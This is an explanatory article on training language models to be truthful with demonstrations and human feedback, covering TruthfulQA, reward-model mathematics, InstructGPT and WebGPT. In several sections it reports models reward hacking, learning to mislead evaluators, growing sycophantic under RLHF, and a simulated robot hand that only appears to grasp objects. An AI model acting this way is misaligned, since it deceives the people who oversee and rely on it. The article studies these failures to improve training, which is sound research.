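# Training language models to be truthful with human demonstrations and human feedback, and the need for labels that say what is true

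## How demonstrations and human feedback train a model, and where truth labels enter

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and some of their answers to factual questions are false. Developers have two main methods for making these models more truthful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as imitation learning or behaviour cloning, people write examples of good answers, called demonstrations, and further training makes the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers that the model has produced, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

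Both methods rely on the people who write or judge the answers, or on a reference those people consult, to determine what is true, and neither method tests this independently. Training works well when those people know the right answer or can recognise it, and less well when nobody can tell which of two answers is true. A ground-truth label records whether an answer is in fact correct, rather than whether someone judged it correct. Such labels are scarce for hard questions, which causes most of the problems with both methods.

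### False answers before any fine-tuning

Both methods start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. That text includes superstition, rumour and fiction as well as textbooks and encyclopedias, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction of all of it equally. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but do not want the model to assert it in half of its answers.

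*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training objective favours it. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People often write that, so it is a good prediction. The paper contrasts this with an arithmetic error, in which GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1241 × 123 instead of 152,643. GPT-3 made that error because it had failed to learn multiplication from its data, not because the wrong answer is common on the web. A larger model that fitted the data better would probably correct the arithmetic, but it would still repeat the superstition, perhaps more often.

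Their benchmark of 817 questions, all on topics about which some people hold false beliefs, supported this for the models of the time. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58% reflects a deliberately hard test. They concluded that scaling up models was less promising than fine-tuning them with an objective other than imitating text from the web.

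Hallucinations, plausible statements that the model makes up, have another origin. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model had no popular misconception about that date to copy. They proved that pretraining leads to errors like this even when every sentence in the training text is true. The proof uses a simpler task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can be used as a sorter by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. The model's rate of false output must then be at least roughly twice the sorter's error rate. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, no sorter can do well on cases that the data barely cover. If 20% of the birthdays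 in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The bound holds for a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data, and pretraining encourages this match. Fine-tuning can produce a model to which the bound no longer applies, for example by training it to abstain by saying "I don't know". But someone must then supply the right correction. To correct an imitative falsehood, that person must know that the popular answer is wrong, and to correct a hallucination, they must know either the fact itself or that the model doesn't know it.

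### Truthfulness and honesty

A false answer can come from a model that has the facts wrong or from one that has them right and states something else. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a report on standards for what AI systems say, bases its definitions on that difference. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. A model that internally represents broken mirrors as unlucky is honest but untruthful when it tells a user that they are.

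A model can easily be truthful without being useful. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore scored informativeness as well. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both truthful and informative to only 21%.

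Honesty is in one respect less demanding than truthfulness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent with limited knowledge can always report what it believes, but not always what is true. Honesty is difficult to check, however. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with ground truth. Both scores require some way of establishing a consistent belief. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

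Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as their standard partly for this reason. They also saw a loophole in an honesty standard, because a system that is rewarded for false statements and penalized only for dishonesty can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehoods. SFT and RLHF both act on what a model says, and the people who supply the training data see only its words. These methods can therefore aim directly at truthfulness rather than honesty, and most experiments with them measure truthfulness.

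### Learning from demonstrations

In SFT a person receives a prompt, $x$, and writes an answer, $y$. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to lower this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of demonstrations, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. Pretraining minimises a loss of the same form over a far larger and less selective body of text.

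Suppose the demonstrator answers the mirror question by writing that the glass breaks and nothing else happens. If the model gives that answer a probability of 10%, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. At 90% it falls to about 0.11. If the demonstrator had written about seven years of bad luck instead, training would have made the superstition more likely in the same way. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the demonstrator's answer, not on whether that answer is true, so the demonstrator has to know the correct answer.

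When demonstrators disagree, the model with the lowest loss gives each answer as often as they do. If one in ten writes a superstition, that model repeats it one time in ten. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of RLHF, makes a related point when it contrasts RLHF with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It calls SFT the behaviourist approach because the model copies conduct that people find desirable without an explicit account of the goal behind it.

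Evans and colleagues suggested several ways to improve the texts that a model imitates. Developers could give more weight to textbooks and academic papers, annotate which claims are true, or train models to retrieve facts from a trusted source. These steps are sensible, but someone still has to decide which texts to trust. Evans and colleagues acknowledged this limit for retrieval, which they thought shifts much of the problem to building reliable sources.

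### Learning from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out what became the standard RLHF pipeline: SFT first, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. An evaluator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses. Someone who cannot recall the date of a treaty may still notice that one of two proposed dates falls before the war the treaty ended.

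To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score, $r$, and supposes that an answer wins a comparison in proportion to the exponential of its score:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by the first exponential, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the logistic function. Solving for the scores gives

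$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

so the difference between two scores is the log odds that a labeler, the hired evaluator, prefers the first answer. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, learns its scores by minimising

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. If the winner leads by 2 points, the loss drops to about 0.13.

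These formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores. A comparison therefore cannot record that both answers are false. An evaluator shown two wrong birthdays still chooses one, and the reward model learns to score the more plausible mistake higher.

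In the last stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The subtracted term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which normally comes from SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on answers somewhat like those that people compared. Casper and colleagues report that without a penalty, language models in reinforcement learning often produce nonsensical text that scores well.

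This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used as the basis of a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, and it cancels when we compare two answers. Training therefore multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their scores. Because training multiplies the starting probability, an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero, however high its score. An evaluator who compares the model's own answers can therefore only pick among what the model already produces, whereas a demonstrator can introduce a new fact.

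### Three rewards

To make a model truthful, RLHF depends on evaluators to recognise what is true and on a reward model to learn their judgments correctly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured each of these steps, and it distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the approval of evaluators, who usually work alone and under time pressure. The training reward is the automatic score used to train the model. Evaluators overlook subtle errors and tend to approve assertive or long answers, so the human reward has these weaknesses, and the training reward inherits them. Raising the training reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

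Wen and colleagues describe the true reward as typically the verdict of experts without time limits, which is too expensive for training at scale. So a ground-truth label is often a human judgment too, made under far better conditions than ordinary human feedback.

The theory of RLHF can obscure the gap between correctness and approval. *RLHF Deciphered* assumes an "oracular" reward function and writes it as $R^*$, the symbol Wen and colleagues use for correctness. But its oracular reward is whatever function governs the evaluators' feedback. If evaluators sincerely prefer the superstition about mirrors, that function ranks the superstition first, and a model that maximises it meets the theory's objective. The usual check on a reward model does not expose the problem either. Developers train a language model on the reward model's scores and ask people to judge the results. Casper and colleagues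 observe that this test relies on the same human approval as the training, so failures in the two are correlated.

Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that language modelling and reinforcement learning from human feedback both "depend on humans as the source of ground truth". A model may learn to be truthful if people reliably penalise falsehoods, and may even become better than its teachers at qualifying uncertain claims, but it will probably produce some falsehoods if some are rewarded. They expected evaluators to make mistakes, because judging whether a statement is true takes longer than judging whether it is witty or appealing, and they expected the problem to get harder as systems became more capable. In the extreme case, they suggested, a human evaluator might be like a hunter-gatherer asked to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

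This argument was based on how the methods work, and it had little experimental evidence behind it at the time. The formulas support it, because after pretraining, information about the world can reach the model only through $D$ or the labels on the comparisons.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

RLHF can work even when evaluators make many mistakes. Suppose that 70% of careful judgments favour the true answer, and that labelers hit the wrong button 20% of the time, whichever answer they meant to choose. The true answer then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of the recorded comparisons. The errors shrink the true answer's majority, but enough data will still reveal it. An estimated preference rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about half a point with 10,000.

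More data does not help when evaluators err in the same direction. A reward model trained on ten thousand comparisons by people who share a misconception learns that misconception with confidence.

An idealised case shows how much the direction of evaluators' preference matters. Suppose a prompt has one true answer and one convincing false answer, and evaluators prefer the false one 60 to 40. The reward model then learns a gap of ln 1.5, about 0.405, in favour of the false answer. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, reinforcement learning that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of the false answer by $e^{4.05}$, about 58. If the starting model gave that answer 10% of the time, its odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 6.4 to 1, so the trained model gives it about 87% of the time. If evaluators instead prefer the true answer 60 to 40, training multiplies that answer's odds by the same factor,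 and its frequency rises from 90% to about 99.8%.

| Evaluators who prefer the false answer | Reward gap in its favour | Factor applied to its odds | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 1/58 | 0.2% |
| 51% | 0.040 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 58 | 87% |

*Every row starts from a model that gives the false answer 10% of the time, with β = 0.1.*

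If 60% of the same crowd wrote the false answer as a demonstration, the best-fitting SFT model would give it 60% of the time. RLHF with a weak enough penalty makes the model give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest. This helps when the majority is right, and it is much of the reason RLHF works as well as it does.

The 87% figure depends on the settings. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the false answer would rise only from 10% to 20%. A particular $\beta$ doesn't mean much by itself, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes. At the original $\beta$, a model that started out giving the false answer one time in a thousand would end at about 5.5%. Real training also stops short of the exact optimum, and its reward model generalises from other prompts instead of learning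 each one separately.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general form of this result. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear when it is inaccurate. They showed that RLHF makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief exactly when endorsement is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's answers. They traced this condition back to the labelers' preferences. Under light training, it depends on the average log odds that labelers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, taken across pairs of such answers, rather than on a simple majority. A few pairs in which labelers overwhelmingly prefer the correction can therefore outweigh many in which they narrowly prefer agreement.

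They then tested whether this condition occurs in practice. For each prompt, in which the user voiced a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The researchers wrote the false beliefs into the prompts and instructed the model to take each side, so the percentage is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary conversation. The direction of the effect is more informative, because it changed with the sign of the reward gap, as the theory predicts.

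Labelers can also make the same errors for reasons unrelated to the question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labelers' preferences may drift when they work for long periods under distressing conditions. Independent fluctuations around a stable judgment would average out as the dataset grows, but a lasting shift would remain even if the labelers never influenced one another. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but presents no measurements of the effect. Part of the argument applies to any shared bias, because developers often check quality by whether labelers agree, and this check doesn't catch errors that labelers share.

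A reward model can acquire a bias that no labeler had. Casper and colleagues point out that if the starting model's confident answers are usually correct, the reward model may learn to reward a confident tone in itself. Reinforcement learning then strengthens that tone whether or not the answer is right.

### Which limits better practice can remove

Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which only a method other than RLHF could overcome. They add that the line between the two is not sharp.

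On this account, developers can reduce mistakes due to limited time, attention or care by paying for more time or training labelers better. They can also address missing information. In one experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand from two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it had grasped the object. Evaluators with a fuller view could have seen that it had not.

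Two of the problems that Casper and colleagues call fundamental bear directly on truth. The first is that people cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well, even with perfect information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The second is that people can be misled. The reward model learns from their approval, so training favours whatever wins approval, including persuasive errors that evaluators fall for.

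A mistake can be systematic and still tractable. Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions among the causes of tractable mistakes, although averaging labels does not remove a misconception that labelers share. Such a mistake is tractable because someone can look up the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends fact-checking, expert labels, and retrieval of source documents when labelers prefer a fluent wrong answer. An evaluator who consults an encyclopedia is still comparing answers, so the method is still RLHF, and that is enough for the mirror question. None of the three remedies supplies a label for a question that no expert or document can settle.

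## InstructGPT: demonstrations and rankings from hired labelers

GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests, such as to explain gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a set of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, the default on the API through which developers use its models. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, said that this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product and that the new models were more truthful than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported the evidence, along with an unusually full account of who the labelers were and what OpenAI asked them to do.

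### The labelers and their data

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They chose people who agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, wrote good replies to sensitive prompts, and together could recognise offensive speech about a range of groups. The screening did not test specifically for factual accuracy.

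The labelers supplied data for SFT and for the reward model. Reinforcement learning needed only prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations were mostly short, with half of the answers to labeler-written prompts at 18 tokens or fewer. The paper prints five demonstrations, and one contains a factual slip. In the source passage, weekly unemployment claims rose from 866,000 to 870,000, but the labeler wrote that they rose from 860,000. This one slip doesn't indicate the overall error rate.

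A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

Labelers who judged the same answers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each pair has one answer that labelers tend to favour, and each labeler independently picks it with probability $p$, then two labelers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.726 when $p$ is about 0.84. On these assumptions, a labeler picks the less favoured answer about one time in six.

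InstructGPT learned widely shared preferences rather than the quirks of the few people who produced its training data. A separate group of contractors, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%.

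These figures do not measure whether the preferred answers were true, and truth hardly mattered for many prompts. In the reward model's data, 45.6% of customer prompts were requests to generate text, such as stories and advertisements, and 12.4% were questions to be answered from general knowledge.

### Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness first in testing

OpenAI told the labelers producing its training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explained that doing the same in training would have meant deciding which requests a model should refuse, and that a model trained to refuse might also turn down harmless ones. They left that problem for later.

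The instructions for the final evaluation told labelers to look for invented details in summaries and for clearly false statements about the world. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer had to reject the premise. Labelers could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice.

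The reward model was trained on rankings that followed the earlier rule. Under that rule, a full answer with a false detail could rank above a thin but accurate one, and the label recorded only which answer ranked higher. The training labels were therefore not ground-truth labels, even when the labeler knew the facts. OpenAI also generally told labelers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. This keeps some guesses out of the data, but also leaves the questions that labelers find hardest without labels.

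Another instruction asked labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned from this to prefer hedging in general. When the largest InstructGPT model was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began with a statement that nobody could predict this accurately and a list of several unknown factors, including the density of the cannonball. The possibility that the pumpkin would be obliterated came only at the end.

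The same model also accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and credited one to "some experts". The researchers chose both prompts to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such answers were. They attributed the sock answer to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, and expected that collecting more would help a great deal.

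### Results on TruthfulQA

Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA. According to Lin and colleagues, its questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. In one version of the test, six sample questions with answers preceded each question. In another, the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

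The paper's introduction says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but its results section calls the improvements "small but significant". The two descriptions probably differ because OpenAI changed how it scored the answers. In a chart published in January 2022, OpenAI reported that truthful and informative answers had risen from 22.4% for GPT-3 to 41.3% for InstructGPT, which is close to a doubling. The SFT model scored 20.6% in the same chart, exactly what the largest SFT model scored in the paper's appendix when a trained language model judged the answers. The doubling therefore probably came from automatic scoring.

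Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, two of the benchmark's creators, then pointed out that the automatic scores overstated the gains of the models trained with reinforcement learning, and the paper thanks them for it. This may be because these models hedge a lot, and an automatic judge can score a hedge as accurate. The phrase "small but significant" describes the results from human judges, which deserve more weight. In the human evaluation, the best model gave truthful and informative answers to about 29% of the questions. The best model in Lin and colleagues' original test did so for 21%, though different people judged the two evaluations.

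The gain shrank by only a couple of percentage points when OpenAI left out the questions chosen to make GPT-3 fail, so the choice of questions does not explain most of the gain.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model was an exception. Human judges rated it slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 of the same size, even though labelers preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger.

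Further training on GPT-3's original training text may explain part of this. Reinforcement learning had lowered the models' scores on some standard language tests, so OpenAI mixed in this text, much of it from the web, when training the models it called InstructGPT. With the six sample questions, the automatic judge rated the smallest model truthful 55% of the time without the extra text and 30% with it, against 31% for GPT-3. The largest model dropped from 76% to 71%. The automatic judge overrated all models of this kind, but that bias matters less when comparing two of them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the mixture might make undesirable behaviour more likely where the original text contains it, and the text does contain the misconceptions TruthfulQA asks about.

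On the automatic scores, a model could also raise its truthfulness by telling the user less. With the six sample questions, SFT raised the largest model's share of truthful answers from 28% to 52%, but nearly all of the gain came from uninformative answers. The share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 25% to 27%. Reinforcement learning could have the same effect when the prompt encouraged it. Given only the instruction to withhold comment unless certain, the 6-billion-parameter model without the extra text gave truthful answers 93% of the time, but answers that were both truthful and informative only 19% of the time.

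### Made-up content before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's other measure of truthfulness used closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, in which the answer should rely on text supplied in the prompt. Labelers marked whether each answer contained information absent from that text. Ouyang and colleagues report that 41% of GPT-3's answers did, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's.

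A labeler can check a summary against the article, so these judgments are closer to ground-truth labels than rankings of overall quality. But they record whether an answer stays within its source, not whether it is true. A labeler would mark a correct fact as made up if the model added it from memory, and would not mark a false statement that the model copied from the article.

OpenAI broke the results down by type of model, combining the three sizes:

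| Model | Made-up content on closed-domain tasks | Truthful and informative on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| SFT only | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 41.3% |

*Lower is better in the middle column and higher is better in the last. The TruthfulQA scores probably come from the automatic judge.*

The 17.2% figure for InstructGPT differs from the paper's 21%, and OpenAI did not explain why. By either figure, InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the model trained only on demonstrations. Some commentators have concluded that the reinforcement learning stage made hallucination worse.

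The comparison does not establish that, because reinforcement learning did not start from the SFT model in the table. OpenAI trained that SFT model for 16 passes through the demonstrations. It trained the starting model separately, for two passes, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The starting model was therefore trained far less on the labelers' short, closely focused answers, and it may have made up more content than the SFT model in the table even before reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not publish how often the starting model made up content.

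Answer length could also explain part of the gap. Longer answers leave more room for made-up content, and the SFT model had learned from demonstrations that were typically a line or two long. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model wrote very short or degenerate answers in a separate test of toxic language. They did not compare rates of made-up content among answers of equal length.

In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asked for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The labeler's demonstration listed only the nine ingredients. InstructGPT added amounts that the recipe didn't specify, including eight zucchini, a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms. It also added an oven temperature and a baking time. A shopper might well find this list more useful if the amounts happened to be right, so labelers who put helpfulness first could have rewarded answers like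 it. This is one plausible way the reinforcement learning stage could increase made-up content.

The table shows only that, on tasks with a supplied text, the finished InstructGPT models made things up more than models trained on demonstrations alone (SFT). The order is reversed on TruthfulQA, where models answer from memory, although the automatic judge exaggerated InstructGPT's lead. John Schulman, a co-author of the paper, argued in 2023 that demonstrations can teach a model to make up facts it does not know. The low SFT figure does not contradict him, because the prompts for the tasks in the table contained the needed facts.

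### A fall in truthfulness after training on general preferences

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested the standard method on smaller, openly available models and found that truthfulness fell. They used three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and one Llama model with 7 billion. They trained on about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained one copy of the result with reinforcement learning and another with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that needs no separate reward model.

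They tested the models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which each question has one correct answer among four or five options. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across all four models and both methods. Most of the fall came from the SFT step.

In their chart caption, Li and colleagues describe truthfulness as falling "slightly", which seems to conflict with a drop of 25%. The two are compatible if the 25% is a share of the starting score, not a number of percentage points. They calculate another of their headline results this way. On a test of recognising immoral actions, the models' error rate fell from 56.8% to an average of about 39%. They report this drop of roughly 17 points as a 31% improvement, which is its share of the starting rate. A 25% drop calculated the same way would take a model from answering 28% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly to 21%.

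Such scores are close to chance, because guessing among four or five options gives 20 to 25%. The small models were already poor at the task before fine-tuning, and some had trouble with its format, which required them to repeat the correct option. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model failed to repeat any option on about 8% of the questions, and the paper doesn't give the rate after fine-tuning. In the sample answer, the model gave the number of the correct option followed by the words of a wrong one. Part of the measured fall could therefore reflect a change in how well the models followed the format.

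There is still good reason to expect the SFT step to do harm here. InstructGPT's demonstrations came from people who set out to write good answers, whereas in this dataset a language model wrote both answers to each prompt, and the preferred one only had to be better than the other. Li and colleagues found that 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT on the preferred answers therefore teaches a model to produce some toxic language, even though learning from the comparisons moves it away from toxicity. Li and colleagues did not count false statements this way, but the same reasoning applies to them.

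A tendency to agree with users may have added to the problem. The models endorsed fewer than 40% of the stereotyped statements they were given before fine-tuning, and more than 80% afterwards. Again, most of the change came from SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that training on data collected for helpfulness makes a model more inclined to agree with users' claims. This cannot directly explain the lower TruthfulQA scores, because their prompts for that test did not include a user's opinion.

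Li and colleagues' result conflicts less with OpenAI's than it seems to, because the one InstructGPT model that did worse than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA was also the smallest, about the size of the smallest Pythia model. Li and colleagues expected larger models to show the same trend, since earlier research had found that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy. Later evidence suggests otherwise, although it does not isolate the effect of general preference data.

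### TruthfulQA and preference training since then

Some of that evidence comes from a repair to the multiple-choice test. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner showed that a test-taker using a few simple rules could in theory answer 79.6% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the question. Several wrong options are often paraphrases of one another, and only one option can be correct, so the test-taker can discard the paraphrases and choose the odd one out.

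The benchmark's creators responded in January 2025 with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which offers one correct answer and one wrong answer of similar form and length. Nearly all the models they tested did better with two options than with the longer list. If models had been exploiting the paraphrases, they should have done better with the longer list. The creators concluded that past scores were probably valid, but they recommended the new version because future models might learn to exploit the paraphrases.

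Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, probably came close to human performance on the new version, while the open models still had room to improve. TruthfulQA is therefore of little further use for evaluating the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models also no longer tend to score worse. By 2025 the most capable models usually scored highest, and even models without any fine-tuning seemed to improve with size.

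*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* says that a high score now requires both knowledge of the subject and a tendency to give the true answer instead of the popular one, and it tries to separate the two by comparing models with and without fine-tuning. Among models with similar results on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, those that had only been pretrained scored well below the chat models. The creators took this as a sign that fine-tuning substantially improves the tendency to give true answers but does not make it perfect.

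This result is more favorable to RLHF than the 2024 study, and it covers much stronger models. But the companies that build chat models do not train them only on general preferences. TruthfulQA's creators attribute part of the improvement to fine-tuning, including RLHF, that targets truthfulness, and they note that developers may design this fine-tuning with TruthfulQA or similar questions as a goal. The gap between pretrained and chat models therefore reflects everything the companies did, including any use of labels checked for accuracy.

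The sycophancy experiment by Shapira and colleagues is more direct evidence about general preferences, because the publicly available reward models it used scored the user's mistake above the correction on some prompts and below it on others. A developer who relies on such a reward model can expect it to improve truthfulness on some questions and reduce it on others, and needs another source of truth to tell which.

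## WebGPT: answers with references that labelers can check

A labeler who does not know whether an answer is true may still be able to tell whether a source supports it. WebGPT, which OpenAI presented in December 2021, was the first large attempt to train a model on that easier judgment. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages from the pages it found and write a paragraph-length answer based on them. Labelers could see the quoted passages when they judged each answer.

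Almost all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One question was why people decided that certain words were "bad". Questions like this have no answer key, and checking the claims in a paragraph-long answer takes research and often expertise.

### A web browser made of text

At each step, the model received a written summary with the question, part of the current web page and a list of its past actions. It replied with a command, such as one to search Bing, follow a link, scroll down or find a phrase on the page. The browser carried out the command and produced a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps.

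The quote command created the references. The model wrote out a passage, and the browser checked whether it appeared on the current page, ignoring capitalization and spacing. If it did, the browser saved it with the page's title and domain name. The model therefore could not invent a quotation, although it could still misread a real one or take it out of context.

Browsing ended when the model gave the command to answer, or when it reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotations. If it had saved at least one quotation, it then received the question and its quotations and wrote an answer. The model could still add claims from memory at this point, and the labelers were responsible for catching them.

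The browser removed links to Reddit and Quora so that the model could not copy answers from those sites. It also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

### What the labelers checked

Contractors used a graphical version of the browser to answer questions, and their commands became the demonstrations for SFT. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, which adds up to more than 5,000 hours of work. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data.

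In the full comparison procedure, labelers rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how much support each claim had, and then chose the more useful answer overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Labelers did not have to do their own research. In the overall choice, they were to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported information and then whether it addressed the question, whereas InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first.

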